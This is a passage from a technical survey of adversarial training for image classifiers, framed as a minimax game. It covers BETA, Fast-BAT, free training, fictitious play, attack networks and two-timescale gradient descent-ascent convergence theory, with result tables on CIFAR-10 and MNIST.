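For training, the learner takes a gradient step on the cross-entropy at that perturbation. The two players now have different losses, and the algorithm uses only the partial gradient. With two classes this makes no difference, because cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(M)) and rises with the only margin. With K classes it is

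$$F=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{M_j}\Big),$$

where y is the correct label. The perturbation with the largest single margin need not maximise this sum, so the missing term can return.

Robey and colleagues say that training against maximised cross-entropy does not guarantee robustness. This seems too strong if the attack is exact. A misclassified image gives its correct class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the worst-case cross-entropy for an image is below 0.69, no allowed perturbation can fool the model. An exact BETA attack gives the same guarantee, but its training loss can be lower than the worst case by up to log(K − 1) for K classes, or about 2.2 for ten classes. The objection applies more directly to tests, where an attack that maximises cross-entropy may miss errors and so overestimate a model's accuracy.

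When used to evaluate robustness, BETA gave accuracies within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack's on nine leading CIFAR-10 models and ran about five times faster on average. A targeted version of PGD did equally well or slightly better on every model.

Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 and let the adversary change each pixel by at most 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of the best version, chosen on held-out images, and of the final version. APGD is the PGD variant in AutoAttack.

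| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, final | APGD, best | APGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 45.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 47.8% | 42.9% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

With the same number of steps and early stopping, BETA was about as robust as PGD. Its main advantage came at the end of training, when it avoided most of the decline in robustness. But it needs far more computation because it attacks every wrong class separately. Some of the differences depend on which attack is used for testing. The final PGD-trained network scored higher under APGD than under 40-step PGD, so APGD must have missed errors that PGD found.

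Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the adversary's use of cross-entropy. Robust accuracy did not decline with BETA, which supports this. But the choice of objective can't be the whole explanation, because adding half a million generated images to CIFAR-10 also nearly removed the decline, as described earlier, without changing the attack's objective.

### Putting the missing term back

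A learner can also keep the mismatched losses and use the total gradient. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this for one-step attacks. It shows that a single sign step from a random start exactly solves a simpler problem, in which the adversary maximises a linear function of the perturbation minus a penalty for moving far from the start. So an approximate attack on the learner's loss can be an exact best response for a different objective G.

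As with sign-step PGD, the missing term is zero except where a sign flips. Zhang and colleagues' method, Fast-BAT, replaces the signs with the gradient, so the perturbation responds smoothly to θ. The learner then adds an estimate of the missing term to its usual update. The estimate includes only pixels strictly between their limits, and it leaves out the curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels, which Zhang and colleagues expect to be small in ReLU networks.

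On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with 10 restarts was 45.5% after one-step sign training, 44.6% after two-step PGD training and 48.8% after Fast-BAT. At 16/255, the accuracies were 21.8%, 24.3% and 27.7%. Fast-BAT took 61 seconds per epoch, compared with 23 seconds for one-step sign training.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the missing term, because Fast-BAT also changes the attack and its starting point. The MNIST experiment with smooth attacks in the previous section tests the total gradient more cleanly, because it kept the attack algorithm the same.

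## What changes when the adversary is learned and carried over between steps?

Most of the adversaries discussed so far start a new search at every learner step. This takes a lot of compute, so many training methods let the adversary continue from where it stopped. The learner's update then depends on the adversary's history as well as on θ, which makes it harder to say what training minimises.

### What makes an adversary "learned"?

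One difference among learned adversaries is how much they share between images. A PGD attack finds a separate perturbation for each image. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) instead trains a single perturbation and adds it to every image. The attack network that Hamm and Mehra use is in between, since it has the same weights for every image but its output depends on the image.

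Methods also differ in what they carry over from one learner step to the next. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) keeps the last perturbation and starts the next search from it, so its adversary depends on earlier steps even though it isn't a network. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020) describes an adversary that has trainable parameters but carries nothing over, because training resets them at every step.

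When the learner updates, the adversary may be close to its optimum or only one step nearer to it than before. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) is unusual because its adversary is a network that takes the opponent's current strategy as input, so its response can change before its weights do.

| Method | Shared between images | Kept between learner steps | Adversary's work before the learner moves |
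|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | Nothing | Nothing | 7 sign steps on CIFAR-10 |
| One distribution per image (Dong and colleagues) | Nothing | Nothing | 7 gradient steps |
| Free training (Shafahi and colleagues) | Nothing within a batch | The perturbation | 1 sign step |
| Fictitious play (Pérolat and colleagues) | One perturbation | All past perturbations | 10,000 to 20,000 steps for each new perturbation |
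| Attack network (Hamm and Mehra) | Network weights | Network weights | 1 gradient step |
| Perturbation generator (Dong and colleagues) | Network weights | Network weights | 1 gradient step |
| Best-response function (Martin and Sandholm) | Not applicable (games) | Network weights | 1 gradient step, plus an immediate reaction to the opponent |

In the first two rows, the attack depends only on θ and chance, so it defines a loss g(θ) of the kind described earlier. In the other rows, the attack also depends on what the adversary has kept from earlier steps.

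### The same θ, pushed both ways

In the toy payoff θω, the learner's gradient is ω. At θ = 0.3, the learner decreases θ if ω = 0.4 and increases it if ω = −0.4. The update is therefore not determined by θ, so it cannot be the gradient of a function of θ alone.

No other function of θ can fall at every step either, because the learner can return to an earlier value of θ. With a step size of 0.1, θ moves from 0.3 to 0.26 when ω = 0.4, and back to 0.3 when ω = −0.4.

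These pairs of values do turn up in training. In simultaneous gradient descent-ascent (GDA), both players compute their gradients at the current pair and then move together:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\omega,\qquad \omega\leftarrow\omega+\eta\,\theta$$

Starting from θ = 0.5 and ω = 0 with η = 0.1, the pair goes through these values:

| Step | θ | ω | Distance from the origin | Worst-case loss |
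|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 16 | −0.013 | 0.541 | 0.541 | 0.013 |
| 32 | −0.586 | −0.028 | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| 47 | −0.018 | −0.631 | 0.632 | 0.018 |
| 63 | 0.684 | −0.003 | 0.684 | 0.684 |
| 79 | −0.015 | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.015 |
| 95 | −0.801 | −0.035 | 0.802 | 0.801 |
| 100 | −0.704 | −0.424 | 0.822 | 0.704 |

At step 16 the learner is almost at the solution, but ω is still large and positive, so θ keeps falling. By the time ω changes sign, the worst-case loss is higher than it was at the start. θ is 0.29 both at step 10, when it is falling, and at step 52, when it is rising.

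The outward drift comes from the finite step size. Each update multiplies θ² + ω² by exactly 1 + η², or 1.01 here, so after 100 steps the pair is about 1.64 times as far from the origin. One full turn takes about 63 steps and multiplies the distance by 1.37. With η = 0.01, a turn takes ten times as many steps and multiplies the distance by only 1.03, but the worst-case loss still rises and falls.

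Alternating the updates doesn't help much either. If the adversary updates after the learner, using the new θ, the quantity θ² + ω² − ηθω stays constant, so (θ, ω) remains on an ellipse and |θ| returns to about 0.5 twice per revolution. With simultaneous updates, the limit of 1 on |ω| eventually stops the growth, but θ keeps swinging between values slightly beyond −1 and 1.

The two players' joint update is not gradient descent on any fixed smooth function of θ and ω. The update moves the pair in the direction (−ω, θ). If this were the downhill direction of some function V(θ, ω), the derivative of V would be ω with respect to θ and −θ with respect to ω. Differentiating the first with respect to ω gives 1, and differentiating the second with respect to θ gives −1, but for a smooth function the two must be equal. Martin and Sandholm call the lack of such a function, known as a potential, the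 main source of difficulty for gradient methods in games. They attribute the cycling on this payoff to the adversary having to relearn its response whenever θ changes sign.

### "Free" adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues avoid nearly all the extra computation of PGD training by using one backward pass to update both the learner and the adversary. The pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to both θ and the pixels. The learner takes a gradient step, and each pixel of the perturbation moves by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Training then clips the perturbation to the range −ε to ε.

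A single attack step would be weak, so training repeats each batch m times in a row and divides the number of passes through the data by m. The perturbation carries over between repeats and then to the next batch, so the learner's first step on a new batch uses a perturbation made for other images. *SORA* (2026), which includes free training as a baseline, attributes this reuse across batches to the existence of universal perturbations, each of which works on many images.

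This is simultaneous descent-ascent with sign steps for the adversary, so one might expect it to cycle as the toy payoff did. On CIFAR-10, with a wide residual network, it instead matched PGD training:

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
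| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

A likely reason is that this adversary's memory is very short. If a pixel's slope has the same sign twice in a row, the pixel ends up at its limit wherever it started. Under the same rule in the toy payoff, ω moves by 1 in the direction of sign(θ) and stays between −1 and 1. From θ = 0.54 and ω = 0, with a learner step of 0.1, θ falls to 0.04 and then cycles between −0.16 and 0.14. A best-response adversary kept it between −0.06 and 0.04. Both ranges shrink in proportion to the learner's step size, because the adversary catches up within a few steps and the learner can't move far in that time. With ordinary gradient steps, the adversary needs more steps to catch up when the step size is smaller, so the swings don't shrink.

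The CIFAR-10 comparison probably overstates how well free training does against PGD training, because the PGD-trained network it used was the one Mądry and colleagues had released. Dong and colleagues measured 45.9% accuracy for that network under a 20-step PGD attack, but 50.0% for a similar one that they trained with PGD and stopped one epoch after the first cut in step size. The stopping point matters here, as it does in robust overfitting. On ImageNet, with each pixel changed by at most 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, free training gave 31.8% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 36.3% for two-step PGD training, which took about 3.5 times as long.

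None of these experiments isolates the effect of carrying over the perturbation, because free training also repeats batches and makes fewer passes through the data. Free training saved a lot of time in 2019, though *Fast is better than free* (2020) notes that it still took over 10 hours on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training can take minutes. Researchers still use it, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

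### One perturbation and an archive of old ones

Pérolat and colleagues keep much more history. They adapt fictitious play, an algorithm from the 1950s in which each player gives a best response to the average of the opponent's past choices. At round n, the classifier should minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}L(\theta,\mathcal D_i),$$

where 𝒟₀ is the clean training set and each later 𝒟ᵢ is the same set with the i-th universal perturbation added to every image. The adversary should find the perturbation that does the most damage on average to all past classifiers. Storing a perturbed data set is cheap, since it only takes one extra image.

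Fictitious play ends with a random choice among the classifiers from all rounds. The toy payoff shows why the latest one isn't enough. If θ must lie between −1 and 1, each of the learner's best responses is at one end of the range, where the worst-case loss is 1. But an even random choice between θ = 1 and θ = −1 has an average payoff of zero against any ω, provided the adversary moves without knowing which one it faces.

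Keeping every classifier takes too much memory for large networks, so Pérolat and colleagues train one network on an average of the losses from all rounds. This gives older data more weight. Once the archive contains two perturbations, the clean images have about 71% of the weight, the first perturbation 21% and the second 8%. In each round on CIFAR-10, they train the classifier for 10,000 steps and then search for a new perturbation against it for 20,000 steps.

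While the archive stays the same, the learner is minimising an ordinary function of θ. That function isn't fixed in advance, because each perturbation depends on the classifier it was made to fool. The frozen images in Hamm and Mehra's 80-round experiment also depended on the classifier, but there each round's attack replaced the previous one. In fictitious play, the nth perturbation gets a weight of only 1/n in the classifier's loss, so the loss keeps changing, but more and more slowly. After 50 rounds, an addition changes the average by about 2%.

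Pérolat and colleagues tested each classifier on the newest universal perturbation, which was not yet in the archive. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16 pixel levels, classifiers trained with fictitious play were more accurate under this attack than those trained with ordinary training or per-image adversarial training. On clean images, they were slightly less accurate than ordinarily trained classifiers but more accurate than adversarially trained ones. The method also improved robustness on ImageNet and against printed-style patches that cover part of an image.

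To their surprise, per-image adversarial training gave no protection against universal perturbations of this size. A per-image adversary can choose a universal perturbation, so a network with a low worst-case loss φ would have resisted it. The per-image training must have failed to make φ low, which they attributed to the unusually large perturbations. Making a new universal perturbation for every batch would have been far too slow, so they did not compare fictitious play with training on only the latest one. The results therefore don't show how much the archive contributed.

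### When does an attack network recover the worst-case loss?

An attack network that is retrained to its optimum after every learner step recovers φ on the training set if it can produce a worst-case perturbation for every training image at once. In principle, a large enough network can do this when all the images are different. If the same image appears with two labels, the network also needs the label as an input, which Hamm and Mehra provide.

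The worst-case loss that a smaller network defines may be much less useful. For example, two images might have losses θδ₁ and −θδ₂, where each perturbation lies between −1 and 1. An adversary that perturbs each image separately can raise both losses to |θ|, so φ(θ) = |θ|. If both images must share one perturbation δ, the average loss is (θδ − θδ)/2, which is zero for every θ and δ. The adversary is still optimal within its class and the objective is fixed, but the objective gives the learner no information for choosing θ.

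Dong and colleagues found a milder version of this loss of strength when they trained a new generator to attack each finished classifier, so that the generator carried over nothing from the classifier's training. Against an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier, 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to 0.0%, while two types of generator reduced it to 9.2% and 9.8%. Against a PGD-trained classifier, the gap nearly vanished, with accuracy at 50.0% under PGD and about 50.4% under the generators. The generator's limited capacity or incomplete training could explain the first gap.

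### Attack networks in training

Hamm and Mehra used an attack network with three fully connected layers of 300 hidden units each. On MNIST, with pixels between −1 and 1 and perturbations limited to 0.2, their best FGSM-trained classifier had an error rate of at most 8.5% under the FGSM attacks they tried, but 95.6% under an attack network trained against it.

They then trained classifiers against the attack network in two ways. The plain version alternates a descent step for the classifier with an ascent step for the network. The other adds a penalty to the classifier's loss:

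$$L(\theta,\omega)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla_\omega L(\theta,\omega)\|^2$$

The gradient ∇_ωL measures how much the adversary could gain by changing its weights, so the penalty steers the classifier away from parameters at which the adversary's next step would greatly increase the classifier's loss. Using the penalty takes less computation than training the adversary to its optimum before every classifier step.

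In the toy payoff, ∇_ωL is θ, so the penalty is γθ²/2. If γ equals the step size of 0.1, simultaneous updates stop spiraling outward but keep circling. With γ = 1, the pair's distance from the origin falls to about 1% of its initial value in 100 steps. This example favors the method because the penalty has its own minimum at the solution.

The table gives the error rates of the finished MNIST classifiers. Hamm and Mehra trained a new attack network for each classifier, so the figures do not depend on how well the classifier had adapted to the attack network used during its training.

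| Pixel limit | Training | Error under FGSM | Error under a new attack network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Plain alternation | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | With penalty | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | Plain alternation | 15.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.3 | With penalty | 11.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.4 | Plain alternation | 33.4% | 89.7% |
| 0.4 | With penalty | 7.9% | 36.4% |

At the largest limit, plain alternation left the classifier almost defenceless against a fresh adversary of the same type, as one would expect if the classifier had adapted to the old attack network rather than to the strongest attack such a network could produce. But the effect is hard to see at smaller limits. On CIFAR-10, the two training methods performed similarly, and gradient attacks remained very effective against classifiers trained with attack networks.

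### Restarting or keeping the adversary's parameters

Dong and colleagues come closer to directly comparing an adversary that restarts with one that persists. For each image, their adversary chooses a probability distribution p over perturbations to maximise the average loss under p plus λ times the entropy of p, which measures how spread out p is. Without the entropy term, the adversary would do best to put all the probability on a worst-case perturbation, which is ordinary adversarial training.

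If the adversary could choose any distribution with a density on the allowed set, the maximum would have a known form:

$$\rho(\theta)=\lambda\log\int_{\Delta}\exp\!\big(L(\theta,\delta)/\lambda\big)\,d\delta$$

This is a smoothed version of φ, with a unique best distribution that gives more probability to higher-loss perturbations. Tied worst cases no longer cause a kink, so the gradient of ρ averages over them. Dong and colleagues prove a version of Danskin's theorem for distributions whose densities are bounded and vary at a limited rate. In practice they use simpler families of distributions, so their training only approximates this ideal.

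One version samples each image's perturbation from that image's own Gaussian distribution, then passes the sample through a function that keeps it within the allowed limits. Training resets the distribution's mean and spread at every learner step and then improves them with seven ascent steps. In two other versions, a generator network produces the perturbations or their distribution. The generator carries its weights over from one learner step to the next and takes one ascent step at the same time as each learner step. The robust accuracy in the table counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack tested.

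| Training on CIFAR-10 | Adversary's parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | Restarted | 86.9% | 48.3% |
| Separate Gaussian per image | Restarted | 86.9% | 50.6% |
| Generator with Gaussian output | Kept | 87.8% | 50.0% |
| Generator with random input | Kept | 88.0% | 49.8% |

Restarting was slightly better here, and also on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Dong and colleagues suspect that the generator lacks the capacity to find suitable perturbations for every image. Weights carried over from earlier steps could also be responsible. This comparison can't separate the two explanations, because the generator versions both share weights across images and carry them over between steps. When Dong and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a version of the TRADES loss that puts less weight on robustness, the order reversed, with the generators reaching 50.8% and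 50.1% and the separate distributions 49.1%.

Keeping the adversary's parameters between steps did little harm and saved a lot of time. The generator versions were nearly twice as fast as PGD training, while the version with separate distributions was nearly five times slower.

The generator's inputs may explain part of this result. Dong and colleagues give it the image and two gradients of the classifier's loss, one at the clean image and one at the FGSM example, because *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* had found that images alone can give poor results. The gradients come from the current classifier, so the generator's output can change as soon as θ does, even if its own weights are old.

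### Learning a rule for responding

The toy payoff shows how much this can help. Suppose the adversary stores a number w instead of an attack ω, and plays ω = wθ. The payoff becomes wθ², so the adversary's gradient with respect to w is θ², which is never negative. Raising w is right whether θ is positive or negative, so the adversary has nothing to relearn when θ changes sign.

When the learner uses the total gradient, 2wθ, starting from θ = 0.5 and w = 0 with both step sizes at 0.1, θ barely moves at first because w is small. It reaches 0.11 after 30 steps and is below 0.001 after 100. The worst-case loss never rises, whereas with a stored ω it was 0.704 after 100 steps.

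Martin and Sandholm use a neural network for this rule. They want to find a Nash equilibrium and measure the distance to one by exploitability, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others' strategies stay fixed. Computing it exactly requires a best response for every player, so the network takes the players' current strategies as input and proposes a response for each. They update the strategies by gradient descent on the estimated exploitability, using the total gradient, and update the network's weights by gradient ascent on it.

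Martin and Sandholm's second method keeps several candidate responses for each player and uses whichever does best against the current strategies. In the toy payoff, two candidates, ω = 0.5 and ω = −0.5, are enough to give the loss 0.5|θ|, which has its minimum at the correct point, θ = 0. If one candidate is always the best, the others never improve, so they train all the candidates but give more weight to those that do better.

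Over 64 trials per game, with a response network of 32 hidden units or ten candidates per player, both methods converged fastest on the payoff xy. They also converged on a three-action game devised by Lloyd Shapley and on a three-player version of matching pennies, where the other methods tested diverged. Both did better than the alternatives at training small GANs.

Martin and Sandholm did not test adversarial examples. A response network for an image classifier would need some description of the classifier's millions of parameters as input. The loss gradients that Dong and colleagues supply are a much smaller description, but they describe the classifier only near the current image.

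A learned rule still carries over its parameters between steps, so the learner's update still depends on those parameters as well as θ. At θ = 0.3, for example, the total gradient is 0.12 if w = 0.2 and −0.12 if w = −0.2. A run that started with a negative w would initially push θ away from zero. In the run above, w settles near 0.37, and from then on the learner is in effect doing gradient descent on 0.37θ², which has the same minimum as the worst-case loss |θ|.

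## Does a faster adversary bring back the fixed loss?

A learned adversary misleads the learner while it is still catching up with the learner's last moves. Making it learn faster should shorten that delay. Two-timescale updates are gradient descent-ascent in which the adversary's step size is τ times the learner's:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\omega),\qquad \omega\leftarrow\omega+\tau\eta\,\nabla_\omega L(\theta,\omega)$$

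If τ is large, the adversary nearly settles before θ has moved much. The learner then faces a near-best response, so by Danskin's theorem its gradient is close to the gradient of φ. How large τ has to be, and whether any τ is enough, depend on the shape of the adversary's problem.

### One payoff at different speeds

Take the toy payoff with a small penalty on ω, and let ω be any real number:

$$L(\theta,\omega)=\theta\omega-\tfrac14\omega^2$$

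The best response is ω = 2θ, so φ(θ) = θ². Continuous-time gradient descent on φ shrinks θ in proportion to e^{−2t}.

With a learned adversary, the two players follow dθ/dt = −ω and dω/dt = τ(θ − ω/2). Trying solutions proportional to e^{st} gives

$$s^2+\frac{\tau}{2}s+\tau=0,$$

and the decay rates are the values of −s. If τ is below 16, the roots are complex and the path oscillates on its way to zero. From τ = 16 both roots are real and the oscillation is gone. At τ = 100 the rates are 2.09 and 47.9. The fast one describes the adversary closing in on its best response, after which θ shrinks at the slow one, with ω = 2.09θ instead of 2θ. As τ grows, the slow rate tends to 2.

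In the last column of the table, the adversary starts with a stale value, ω = −0.8 at θ = 0.5, where the worst-case loss is 0.25.

| Speed ratio τ | Decay rate of θ | Oscillates? | Highest worst-case loss on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | Yes | 0.71 |
| 16 | 4 | No | 0.28 |
| 100 | 2.09 | No | 0.254 |
| Exact best response | 2 | No | 0.25 |

So the worst-case loss can still rise at τ = 100, but only briefly and by very little. No finite speed removes the effect entirely, because if ω is stale enough, the learner's gradient always has the wrong sign at first.

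One fixed function does fall throughout, although it depends on both players. For this payoff, consider

$$V(\theta,\omega)=\varphi(\theta)+\big(\varphi(\theta)-L(\theta,\omega)\big)=\theta^2+\big(\theta-\tfrac{\omega}{2}\big)^2.$$

The term in brackets is the adversary's shortfall, the loss it fails to find. Differentiating V along the path gives dV/dt = −4θ² − (τ − 4)(θ − ω/2)², so for τ above 4, V falls until both players reach zero. The worst-case loss can rise only while the shortfall falls faster.

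Discrete steps limit how fast the adversary can move. An adversary step size τη above 4 would overshoot the best response by more than the original error, so τ = 100 requires η below 0.04. Once the adversary's step size reaches that limit, raising τ further requires a smaller η, which slows the learner.

### Speed without curvature

Without the ω² term, the payoff is θω again and the equation becomes s² + τ = 0. Its roots are purely imaginary, so the path cycles at every τ. A faster adversary only speeds up the cycle, and θ still returns to its starting amplitude each time around. This is because, without the penalty, the adversary has no finite best response to settle on.

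Limiting ω to the range from −1 to 1 restores a best response, and a faster adversary then keeps θ closer to the minimum of |θ|, although θ never stops cycling. If training starts at θ = 0.5 and ω = 0 with τ = 100, ω quickly reaches 1 and stays there until θ crosses zero. From then on τθ² + ω² stays at 1, so θ swings between −0.1 and 0.1. In general, once the adversary is fast enough for ω to reach its limit, θ swings between −1/√τ and 1/√τ.

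### Borkar's theorem

The general argument comes from stochastic approximation, the study of iterative updates that use noisy measurements. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed a pair of such updates through their continuous-time limit. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, restate the result for machine learning. With the original global version of the fourth condition, it requires the following:

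- Each player's update direction changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the parameters.
- Both players' step sizes shrink, slowly enough that their sum is infinite and fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The learner's step size divided by the adversary's tends to zero.
- The noise in the gradients averages to zero given everything that has happened so far, and its variance is bounded.
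- For every fixed θ, the adversary's noise-free dynamics lead from any start to a single point λ(θ), which changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in θ. If the adversary always sits at λ(θ), the learner's dynamics lead from any start to a single point θ*.
- The parameters stay bounded during training.

Under these conditions, the pair converges to (θ*, λ(θ*)) with probability one. In a zero-sum game where λ(θ) is the best response, the learner's limiting dynamics are gradient descent on φ, so θ* minimises φ. If the players have different losses, the theorem still applies, but the limiting dynamics may not be descent on any function, as in the earlier example, where the learner circles against an exact best response.

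The second condition makes τ grow without limit during training. If the adversary's step at update n is n^{−0.6} and the learner's is 1/n, their ratio is about 16 after a thousand updates and 251 after a million. The proof relies on the learner eventually moving so slowly that the adversary has time to converge, but the theorem gives no estimate of how long that takes.

Heusel and colleagues relax the fourth condition so that the two equilibria need only attract nearby starting points. They note that ReLU networks fail the first condition, and they suggest using weight decay to satisfy the fourth. They add that when both players learn at comparable speeds, one can prove only that the parameters keep returning to a neighbourhood of the solution, and that this neighbourhood can be very large. They also warn that step sizes do not directly measure speed, because the same step can disturb one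 player much more than the other.

### How fast is fast enough?

A finite ratio is enough if the payoff is strongly concave in ω, and we can roughly estimate its size. Let ℓ bound how fast the gradients of L change, let μ be the least downward curvature in ω, and let κ = ℓ/μ be the condition number. κ is large when the adversary's problem is very flat in some directions and steep in others.

An ascent step of size 1/ℓ cuts the adversary's distance from its best response by at least a fraction 1/κ, while a learner step of length d can move the best response by up to κd. These effects balance when the adversary is about κ²d from its best response, and the learner's gradient is then off by up to ℓκ²d. Since d is the learner's step size times the length of its gradient, the error stays smaller than the gradient if the learner's step size is below about 1/(ℓκ²), which is κ² times smaller than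 the adversary's.

The theorem in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) has the same scaling. It allows the learner's loss to be non-convex and assumes the adversary's choices form a convex, bounded set. With an adversary step of 1/ℓ and a learner step of 1/(16(κ+1)²ℓ), the number of gradient computations needed to find a point where ∇φ has length at most ε is proportional to κ²/ε². With noisy gradients, the number is proportional to κ³/ε⁴, and the batch size is proportional to κ/ε².

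For κ = 10, these step sizes give a ratio of 1,936. They are safe but can be very conservative. For example, the payoff θω − ω²/4 has κ of about 2.6, which gives a ratio of about 203, even though its path converges at every positive τ.

If L is concave in ω but not strongly so, φ can have kinks, and the guarantee applies to a smoothed version of φ. The ratio it requires grows as 1/ε⁴, and the number of gradient computations grows as 1/ε⁶. The payoff θω with ω between −1 and 1 is an example. For this payoff, ε = 0.1 means getting θ within 0.05 of zero, and the guarantee requires a ratio of about 164 million. In continuous time, a ratio of 400 is enough to keep the cycle within that range.

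Lin and colleagues explain how a convergence theorem can apply to a game that cycles. Their theorem guarantees only that training visits a point where φ is nearly stationary, and both players can leave it afterwards. In the game θω, the learner passes through the minimum of φ twice per cycle.

These results for smooth payoffs date from 2020. The later version adds payoffs with kinks in θ, for which the number of exact-gradient computations grows roughly as 1/ε⁶ even when the adversary's problem is strongly concave. It presents ReLU networks as an application, but it requires the payoff to become convex in θ after adding a large enough multiple of ‖θ‖². This excludes some ReLU networks, because they can produce kinks like the one in −|θ|, which stays nonconvex whatever multiple is added.

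### Is κ² necessary?

*On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (2022) proves that a ratio of order κ is necessary and sufficient to guarantee convergence from a start near a solution. Guarantees that hold from a distant start have needed κ², and until recently it was unclear whether the algorithm itself required this or only the proofs did.

Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, settles the question for a wider class of payoffs. These satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition in ω:

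$$\tfrac12\|\nabla_\omega L(\theta,\omega)\|^2\;\ge\;\mu\,\big(\varphi(\theta)-L(\theta,\omega)\big)$$

Under this condition, the adversary's gradient can be zero only at a global maximum. The payoff need not be concave, and several values of ω may reach the maximum. The condition therefore suits neural-network adversaries better than strong concavity does, because many settings of a network's weights can compute the same function.

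For this class, Ha proves that a fixed ratio of smaller order than κ² can permanently keep training away from any stationary point of φ. Ratios above κ² work but are slower, since the lower bound on the number of steps grows in proportion to the ratio. So κ² is the best order for a fixed ratio with step sizes that never increase, and tuning cannot improve on the order κ²/ε² steps needed with exact gradients. A modified method, Smoothed-AGDA, reduces the dependence on κ from κ² to κ.

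When both players move at the same speed, the PŁ condition does not guarantee convergence, even if it holds for both. Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, constructs a smooth payoff of two variables whose only critical point is a saddle point. The players converge to it if they start nearby, but circle it forever if they start in a region farther out. The same happens in a second example, which is strongly convex in the learner's variable. Mourrat proves these results in continuous time and expects the discrete algorithm to behave the same way.

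| Adversary's problem | Ratio τ | What the ratio achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave, start near a solution | Order κ; less can fail | Local convergence |
| Strongly concave, any start | Order κ² is enough | Visits ‖∇φ‖ ≤ ε in order κ²/ε² gradients |
| PŁ, any start | Order κ²; less can fail | Order κ²/ε² gradients, the best possible for this method |
| Concave, any start | Order 1/ε⁴ is enough | Visits a nearly stationary point of a smoothed φ in order 1/ε⁶ gradients |

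### Local minimax points

Deep networks usually satisfy none of these conditions over their whole parameter space, but we can still describe the points where training can settle. Jin and colleagues call (θ*, ω*) a local minimax point if ω* is a local maximum of L(θ*, ·) and, for every small enough r, θ* is a local minimum of the worst-case loss when the adversary must choose ω within distance r of ω*. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) describes the learner at such a point as doing robust optimisation on an infinitesimal scale.

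In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the payoff is −θ² + 5θω − ω². The adversary's best response is ω = 2.5θ, so φ(θ) = 5.25θ², which has its minimum at zero. The pair (0, 0) is a local minimax point because any move by the learner raises the payoff once the adversary responds. It is not a local Nash equilibrium, because with ω held at zero the learner could lower the payoff by moving θ in either direction.

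In continuous time the players follow dθ/dt = 2θ − 5ω and dω/dt = τ(5θ − 2ω), where τ is the adversary's speed relative to the learner's. The learner's own term pushes it away from zero at rate 2, and the adversary's damping acts at rate 2τ, so they converge exactly when τ is above 1. If the adversary is slower than the learner, they spiral outwards.

The threshold for τ can be arbitrarily high. For −10θ² + 10θω − ω², the worst-case loss is 15θ², and τ must exceed 10 for stability. Jin and colleagues prove that no fixed value of τ makes every local minimax point stable. They also prove that as τ tends to infinity, the stable points become the strict local minimax points, where the curvature conditions hold strictly, except possibly where the payoff's curvature in ω is degenerate.

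Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, replace the infinite limit with a finite threshold. Suppose that at a stationary point neither the payoff's curvature in ω nor the curvature of the resulting local worst-case loss is degenerate. Then the point is a strict local minimax point if and only if there is a finite τ* such that it is stable at every ratio above τ*. If a point is stable at equal speeds but is not a strict local minimax point, it is unstable at every ratio above some finite value. They give a four-variable example of a strict local minimax point that becomes stable at τ = 2, and another of a point that is not strict local minimax and becomes unstable at τ = 2.

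This happens because the rates separate, as they did in the first example, where they were 2.09 and 47.9. At large τ, one group of rates approaches the curvatures of the local worst-case loss. The other grows in proportion to τ and describes how fast the adversary settles. The learner's stability then depends on whether those curvatures are positive.

Fiez and Ratliff also show how to compute τ* from the second derivatives at the point. This doesn't help much in choosing a ratio for a large network before training, because the point isn't known yet. All of these results are local, so they don't show that training gets near such a point.

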